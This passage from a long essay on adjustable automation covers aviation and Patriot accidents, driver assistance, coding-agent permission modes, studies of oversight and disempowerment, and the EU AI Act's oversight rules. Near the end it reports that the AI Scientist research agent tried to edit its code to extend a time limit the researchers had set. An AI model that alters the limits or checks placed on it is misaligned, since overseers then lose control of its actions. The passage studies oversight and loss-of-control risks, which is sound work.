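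Modes can also change without an order from the pilot. For example, if the aircraft can't keep to its planned descent path, the system may stop holding the path and hold the speed instead. An airliner is therefore partly adaptable and partly adaptive. The working group found that reading each new mode aloud did not fully protect crews from confusion. Crews avoided confusion by knowing in advance what a mode would do. Learning this takes time. In a Boeing survey that the group cites, 62% of pilots needed between three and twelve months of airline flying to feel comfortable with the flight management system.

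### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 291 passengers. The weather was clear and the crew were making a visual approach. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He was still gaining experience as a captain on the 777, and the captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor. The table shows how their actions changed the automation. AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade-press account of the board's findings, is the source for the 3,000-foot setting.

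| What the crew did | What the automation did |
|---|---|
| Set a target height of 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing | Continued the descent |
| Selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to its target height | Began to climb, because the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | Put the autothrottle into "hold", in which it does not control speed |
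| Pitched the nose down | Left the engines at idle |
| Turned off the flight directors, but never had both off at once | Left the autothrottle in hold |

The last step mattered because the autothrottle was programmed to change mode if both flight directors were off together, even briefly. It would then have kept the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then one back on, which would have had this effect, but the instructor followed it only loosely.

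Hold mode made temporary thrust adjustments more convenient. According to Cox, an NTSB investigator, pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to make them. With hold mode, the autothrottle senses that the pilot is moving the levers and yields control. When the pilot on this flight pulled a lever, he reduced the thrust but also unknowingly changed the level of automation, taking over a function he thought the autothrottle was still performing.

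Neither pilot noticed, nor did a third pilot who was observing. The pilot flying had not called out "flight level change" when he selected it. According to the NTSB presentation *Operational Factors*, he selected it just before the instructor set the flaps, and the board thought the instructor was probably focused on the flaps.

At 500 feet the aircraft was only slightly above its proper path, and its speed looked right at 137 knots, though it was falling quickly. But the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Under Asiana's procedures, either was a reason to abandon the landing. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

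The pilots had full authority throughout, since they could have restored the thrust by pushing the levers forward. But they lacked awareness, and they used that authority too late to help. A label such as "partly automated" would have been accurate, but the pilots could not have learned from it who was controlling the speed.

The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring and their late decision among the probable causes. It listed fatigue, the complexity of the automation, and the inadequate description of that automation in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors. The board also judged that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. That judgement is less certain than the finding about the flight directors, which anyone can verify by checking how the software responds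 to two switches. The judgement about training can't be tested in the same way, because nobody can rerun the approach with a more practised pilot.

### Airline policies and manual skill

Asiana's policy encouraged full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on ordinary flights. At other airlines, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found policies that ranged from letting pilots use whatever automation they thought appropriate to requiring the highest level possible in the circumstances.

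Some airlines had already abandoned policies based on a hierarchy of levels. The group also questioned the common rule that confused pilots should switch off all automation and fly by hand until they understand the situation. In some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and keep the automatic thrust. The Asiana pilot disconnected his autopilot but still needed automatic thrust, so a clear indication that he no longer had it would have helped him.

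The FAA adopted the group's view of levels in its 2022 guidance. It accepts that levels may be useful for communication, but advises airlines not to define their policies by them, except for "everything on" and "everything off", and instead to explain which combinations of automated systems suit which situations. The guidance also shifts the emphasis from operating the automation to managing the flight path. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, had recommended this shift after noting that existing policies focused on the systems or on specified levels rather than on what pilots were using them to achieve.

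Under the guidance, the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane", whether the automation is on or off. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but as a description it would mean that the pilot was controlling the airplane even in the last minute of flight 214.

Pilots can only meet that responsibility if they can still fly by hand, and most get little practice. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes how pilots have gone from flying manually to mostly monitoring systems. In the working group's interviews, almost every group of airline staff and trainers mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few could provide direct evidence because airlines do not usually measure it. The working group cites a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, who found that pilots of more automated aircraft handled the controls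 differently from pilots of less automated ones, particularly when something was wrong. That finding supports Bainbridge's prediction, but it does not show how quickly skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

Some pilots told the group that they lacked confidence in their own flying and were more comfortable letting the automation deal with a situation, as Lee and Moray's model would predict.

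The FAA's remedy is to let pilots choose manual flight more often. Its guidance asks airlines to encourage hand-flying, including occasional whole departures and arrivals, and potentially entire flights. The captain decides when it is safe, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the state of the aircraft. The agency advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It also wants tests that pilots cannot rehearse, since many standard hand-flown exercises are familiar and repetitive. One suggestion is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors or automatic thrust.

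Leaving the decision to the captain is reasonable on any single flight, but over a career the pilots who most need practice may be the least inclined to take it. All user-set levels share this weakness. The guidance is also not binding, and some modern routes require such precision that pilots are not allowed to fly them by hand. One airline partly addressed the problem by having pilots fly precision approaches by hand instead of letting the autopilot land, using a display that projects flight guidance in front of the windscreen. In the airline's experience, the pilots were more engaged and readier to abandon the landing.

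### Reading accident figures

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that investigators had identified a manual-handling error in over 60% of the accidents it reviewed and a mode-selection error in 27%. In over half of the accidents, pilots were out of the control loop and not ready to take over, and in roughly a quarter they were overconfident in the automation.

These figures do not measure how dangerous each factor is, because a problem can appear in many accidents simply by being common. Equipment malfunctions, for example, played a part in 15% of the accidents, but the observers recorded them as a threat on 20% of normal flights. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because observers and investigators apply different standards. To show that being out of the loop causes crashes, researchers would need to know how often pilots are out of the loop on flights that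 land safely.

The Asiana crew's decision to continue was also typical of crews on normal flights. When observed crews flew an unstable approach, 87% landed safely and within all limits, and another 10% landed safely but exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down a little long. Only 3% followed the rule by abandoning the landing and climbing away, and nearly all of those exceeded a limit in doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Climbing away is therefore difficult, and pilots who continue instead are almost always rewarded with a normal landing.

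Crews also often skipped or shortened their cross-checks of data in the flight management system, and this rarely led to any deviation. One airline called the resulting attitude a "lack of suspicion". Laboratory experiments on complacency find much the same thing, but in a cockpit, crews may spend years learning that skipped checks usually do no harm before a flight on which they regret skipping one.

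An accident report is good evidence that a sequence of events can happen, and often of how the machine produced it. It can't show how often the sequence occurs, or whether dividing the work differently would have caused fewer accidents overall. The working group pointed out that very few sources record the occasions when pilots prevent an accident. Counting only accidents therefore makes the people in a system look worse than they are.

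### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a US Army system that uses a radar, computers and missile launchers to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6.

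Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies suggested that its software was too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

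That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. The Army was pleased with Patriot after the war, and according to Hawley this led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. He warned colleagues about this in 1992, without success.

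Crews could therefore choose the mode only in a narrow sense, because doctrine, training and the last war had largely determined which mode they used. The Defense Science Board (2005) similarly concluded that the operating procedure in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board's agreement is useful because Hawley's account is partly a personal recollection, and the Army had ignored his advice.

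### The friendly-fire losses of 2003

In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F-18. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

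The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down the aircraft in roughly one of every 20,000. Yet two of the eleven targets in Hawley's count, or 18%, were friendly. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny misidentification rate makes a large share of the targets friendly. The false-alarm rate in Sheridan and Parasuraman's calculation matters for the same reason.

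After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, they added a level of automation that the designers had not provided, which kept the speed of automatic tracking and restored a human decision before launch.

The F-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference between radars created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion wanted to prepare to fire, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. As on the Asiana flight, someone took an ordinary action without considering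 that it would also affect who was making the decision.

The mode applied to ballistic missiles, and that limit should have protected aircraft, but in both losses the system had classified a friendly aircraft as a missile. It classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F-18 as a ballistic missile. A crew can choose a high level of automation for one kind of target, but if the computer also classifies the targets, its classifications determine which aircraft that level covers.

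An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer for not destroying the missile in flight, which operators can do. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, and that the Army had not prepared people for it.

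### Operators or designers

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the losses further back, to how the Pentagon bought the software. Patriot's contractor developed the system in a fixed sequence and did not test whether operators could cope with it until near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Patriot's electronic system for telling friend from foe had already performed badly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

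These explanations overlap, and the evidence can't fully separate them. With a reliable way to identify friendly aircraft, crews might have used automatic mode for years without a loss. With better training, they might have caught the bad identifications, though the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there were often too few data to establish exact causes. According to *Machine Failing*, official inquiries are also biased because the military operators who usually staff them avoid implicating the senior officials who buy the equipment. This makes their reports better evidence about the last few minutes before an accident than about the previous twenty years.

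The Defense Science Board's remedy was to give operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. That support is essential, because a human decision is not a safeguard in itself. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. Aegis did not display how fast a target was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. *Machine Failing* reports that one of the system's engineers, a veteran of earlier ships, had argued unsuccessfully for such a display in the 1970s.

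### Drivers and partial automation

Pilots and Patriot crews train for their equipment, but a driver can buy a car that steers and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, and start using both functions on the way home without any training. These are Level 2 systems, so the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 drivers and filmed them for a month. Some had a Volvo that could steer as well as control its speed. Drivers using both functions were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

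An increase over a few weeks in how much the same drivers look away from the road is better evidence of automation's effect than a simple comparison of driving with and without it. Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and they tend to do so on easy roads, where they might look away more anyway. The increase could also have other causes, such as drivers getting used to the camera. A driver who looks away more has also not necessarily become more likely to crash. Few field trials are large enough to include many crashes, so they measure behaviour instead.

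Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders that grow more insistent if the driver does not respond. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and had not used its Autopilot system before. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. About half of these came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

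Drivers soon learned to respond before a reminder escalated. The institute's researchers concluded that reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to make sure drivers also pay more attention. Drivers can learn to tug the wheel without paying attention to the road, just as Bainbridge's operators filled in a log without noticing the numbers.

### A system that takes control itself

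Automatic ground-collision avoidance, the earlier example of level 7, works the other way round. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019.

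In the best-known case, a student pilot training in Arizona in 2016 lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft dived towards the ground and the system recovered it. An unconscious pilot has authority over the aircraft but cannot use it, so a selectable level would have helped only if somebody had selected it beforehand.

The count of saves also has no control group. It is fairly safe to assume that an aircraft with an unconscious pilot would have crashed, but a distracted pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The count leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't give a success rate.

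The designers anticipated that pilots might resent a computer that takes the controls, so they ranked their aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so, and the pilot can override it. Inagaki argued for the same kind of limited authority, over one function and for a few seconds, near the end of a takeoff run. The pilot still flies by hand the rest of the time, so the system takes away almost none of the practice needed to manage without it.

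## Adjustable autonomy in AI agents and disempowerment

Large language models have brought adjustable automation to office work. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to plan how to reach a goal given in plain language, then carries out the plan with tools such as a web browser or a file system. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) contrast two developers' definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, stresses that the model keeps control over how it does the task.

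Either way, the user supplies the goal and the machine chooses the method. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. An autopilot holds the altitude the pilot selected, but an agent that cleans up laboratory data also decides which measurements count as errors. In the 2000 model's terms, a single request can hand over all four functions, from gathering information to acting on it.

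### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The last column of the table compares these user roles with the ten levels of decision-making.

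| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest actions | Plan the work, and start or approve each action | 2 to 5 |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work, or take over any part of it | Varies with each part of the work |
| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Give feedback and request changes | None |
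| Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches an important action | Approve those actions, and choose in advance when the agent must ask | 5 for those actions, 7 or higher for the rest |
| Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the activity logs, and press an emergency off switch | About 8 |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. An operator plans the research and gets suggestions for search terms. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and tells it which topics to explore. An approver might only supply a password and confirm the format of the report, and an observer receives the finished report.

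The consultant role, in which the person advises and the agent decides, has no equivalent on the older scale. It reverses the arrangement at levels 2 to 4, where the computer advises and the person decides. Level 6, where the computer acts unless the person objects in time, has no equivalent among the five roles. Someone who knows only the roles could overlook the difference between an agent that waits for approval and one that proceeds unless someone objects.

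The ten levels also assume that the user is a person, but for Feng and colleagues the user can be another AI. For example, if a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. An agent with an "approver" may therefore run without a person approving anything.

Companies can use the roles to sort their agents by risk. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the idea back to Sheridan and Verplank and treat any agent with only an observer as high-risk. An agent also counts as high-risk if it scores badly on any of twelve features, such as whether people can undo its actions. This addition is sensible because a role describes how closely someone supervises an agent, not how much damage a mistake would do.

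### Approval settings in coding agents

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on the user's computer. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, Claude Code asked permission by default before every file change and command. Users can now choose among several permission settings.

| Setting | What happens before an action | Nearest of the ten levels |
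|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user says yes or no | 5 |
| Allow rules | Commands that match the user's rules run at once, and others wait for a yes | 5 or 7, depending on the command |
| Auto mode | A second program checks the action and either allows or blocks it | 7, with a check by software |
| Bypass permissions | The action runs without a prompt | 7 |

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the second program checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

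A user who selects auto mode is therefore choosing adaptive automation, in which the system decides what needs a person's attention. The mode also restricts the user. It ignores allow rules broad enough to let almost any command run, and it is meant to refuse to send code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them anyway, the user has to leave the mode or run the command by hand.

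Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in late October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can switch modes with a keystroke, and administrators can set an organisation's default or turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In a security test, Anthropic compared its auto and bypass modes with the Auto-review and Full Access modes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

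These settings determine only who checks an action, so a user could approve every command and still have no say in an assumption about the goal that the agent made before the first one. Claude can also present a plan for approval, which gives the user a chance to correct such assumptions.

### How people use the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

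This steady move towards more automation differs from laboratory studies, where most people settled on an intermediate level and rarely changed it. Part of the difference may arise because people who disliked the agent's work would probably have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

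The August announcement gives later figures. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. About half of command-line Claude Code users had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

### Monitoring or fading oversight

Anthropic interprets the early data as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

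The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. That figure proves little by itself, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and many may need no correction. The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence of careful monitoring. People who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn approval off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if people paid no more attention than before.

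People also interrupt for a mix of reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input from a person.

Data from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software, are less reassuring. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical, but the agent also makes more decisions that could be wrong.

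How much people lose by giving up approval depends on how well approval worked. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to see whether people catch dangerous ones. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

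Requiring both checks would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A second check adds little if the person approves nearly everything. The person in the earlier invented example was a useful second check because they caught 80% of failures.

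The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own work is at risk, and they knew the code less well. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can run longer without a person. It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result points the same way but is harder to interpret, because people chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

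The data suggest that people were already checking individual commands less carefully while they still had to approve them, so turning the prompts off gave up much less protection than the name "manual approval" implies. It is unclear whether monitoring has replaced that oversight, because neither study tested whether people watching an agent run would notice a staged fault. Users reject 39% of plans, which is the most encouraging figure. A plan deals with what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent, and it arrives before the work starts. Some of those rejections may reflect poor plans, but people are clearly reading them.

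Passi and Singh argue that to intervene, people need to know what an agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. They give the example of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who saw only the finished results might not have noticed. Users may also misjudge their own part in the work. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over.

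### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

People can also hand over decisions by asking a chatbot what to do, without any approval setting. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful cases of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

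The study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude wrote.

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
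|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically relies on Claude to judge right and wrong | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

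These rates are approximate. The model's grades were within one step of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that standard is lenient when there are only four grades. A program that graded everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. Actual harm is probably undercounted, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

The study also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when a user showed signs of having acted against their own values. But they were above average when a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user did not know it was false. Confidence was a poor guide in the Idaho plant for much the same reason.

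These users asked Claude what to say to a partner or an employer, received a complete script and often appeared to send it unchanged. They kept their authority throughout and could have stopped at any time. This is the simplest form of user-set delegation, and it shows that people who delegate freely may not later endorse what they handed over.

The study does not settle whether agents weaken people's ability to take control. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Under this definition, someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered. Most of what they measured does not apply to Bainbridge's operator, who must take over a plant when out of practice. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a habit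 as it developed.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Before working on the conversation study, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote a paper about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the future without any AI seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and productive, while one that lives on oil revenue has less reason to attend to its citizens.

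If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, both reasons weaken. Workers cannot threaten to strike if machines can replace them, and consumers without wages have less to spend. Competition then pushes companies to give up human oversight, because a company that keeps strict oversight makes decisions more slowly than one that lets AI decide, and eventually loses business to it. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries.

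Each decision in this process can be free and sensible for the person making it, and each AI can do exactly what its user asks. Elections and boards of directors may survive while officials and directors rely on AI to identify their options. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, because by then people would lack the economic and political power to reverse it.

Coding agents are a small example of the pressure. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. If the mode caused the whole difference, a company that insisted on manual approval would need a quarter more programmers to keep up. The true effect may be smaller, because the most productive programmers may have adopted auto mode first. In this case, the company might lose little safety by switching, since the testers caught so few dangerous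 commands, but competition rewards companies for dropping any slow review, including one that works.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that an AI that shared human aims could be less selfish and more competent than human decision-makers, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to treating every transfer of control as a loss, but it depends on whose aims the AI shares. Companies and governments deploy most of the important systems, and an AI that faithfully serves an organisation will serve its interests even where they differ from the public's.

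The same essay asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge, since a gradual process gives more warning than a sudden takeover. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the outcome would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that growing wealth could hide the loss of influence and that the means of correcting it would weaken at the same time. Their answer resembles the circularity objection to user-set levels, which is that operators working at a high level lose the skill they need to choose a lower one.

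People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, or governments could tax those companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that either could keep people well off. But redistribution would make the political problem more serious, because people would live on payments from a government that no longer depends on them.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people for much of their work, people would keep their bargaining power.

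Kulveit and colleagues explain how disempowerment could happen and support their account with historical comparisons, but this cannot show how likely it is. Their claim about competition is the most convincing, because companies already have a reason to remove people from slow decisions. The claim that nobody could reverse the process is much harder to support. They propose measuring the trend, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which would help test both claims.

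### Personal settings and pressure on organisations

People can use a setting to resist this pressure only if they control the setting, and at work the employer often controls it. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Even if employees can switch back, those who do may complete less work than their colleagues, and their managers will see the difference. An employee who makes the cautious choice bears the disadvantages, while much of the benefit goes to others.

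An employer can relieve that pressure by setting a minimum for everyone, such as human review of any change to a payment system. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations make people responsible for oversight only if they also give them the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. Otherwise people may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. But the employer also has competitors, and faces the same choice its employees did.

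A rule that binds all competitors avoids this problem. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, based on its tools and where it will work. Users could then choose any level up to that limit. The scheme would protect people only where it applied, and companies in other countries might still gain by ignoring it.

User-set levels are still useful within such limits, because they let people match the automation to the task and keep some practice in doing the work themselves. But they cannot stop a company from deciding that it no longer needs the person who sets them.

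### Oversight as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a rule of this kind for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

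The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

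These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers people's authority to intervene and much of what they need to be able to do so, which is more than a stop button provides. It doesn't specify how often they must use that authority, so an overseer who approves 97% of proposals could satisfy it. Whether it applies depends on what a system is used for, so an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk just because it works alone for hours. Liu and colleagues note that the Act predates the widespread use of agents.

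Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control of the company's models above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to a report in THE Journal, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

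Under this code, the model must always accept shutdown, so a user who chose the highest level of automation would keep the power to stop it. That would rule out level 10, where the computer ignores the person, but still allow level 9, where the computer informs the person only if its own program calls for it. A person at level 9 might therefore never learn of a reason to shut the model down.
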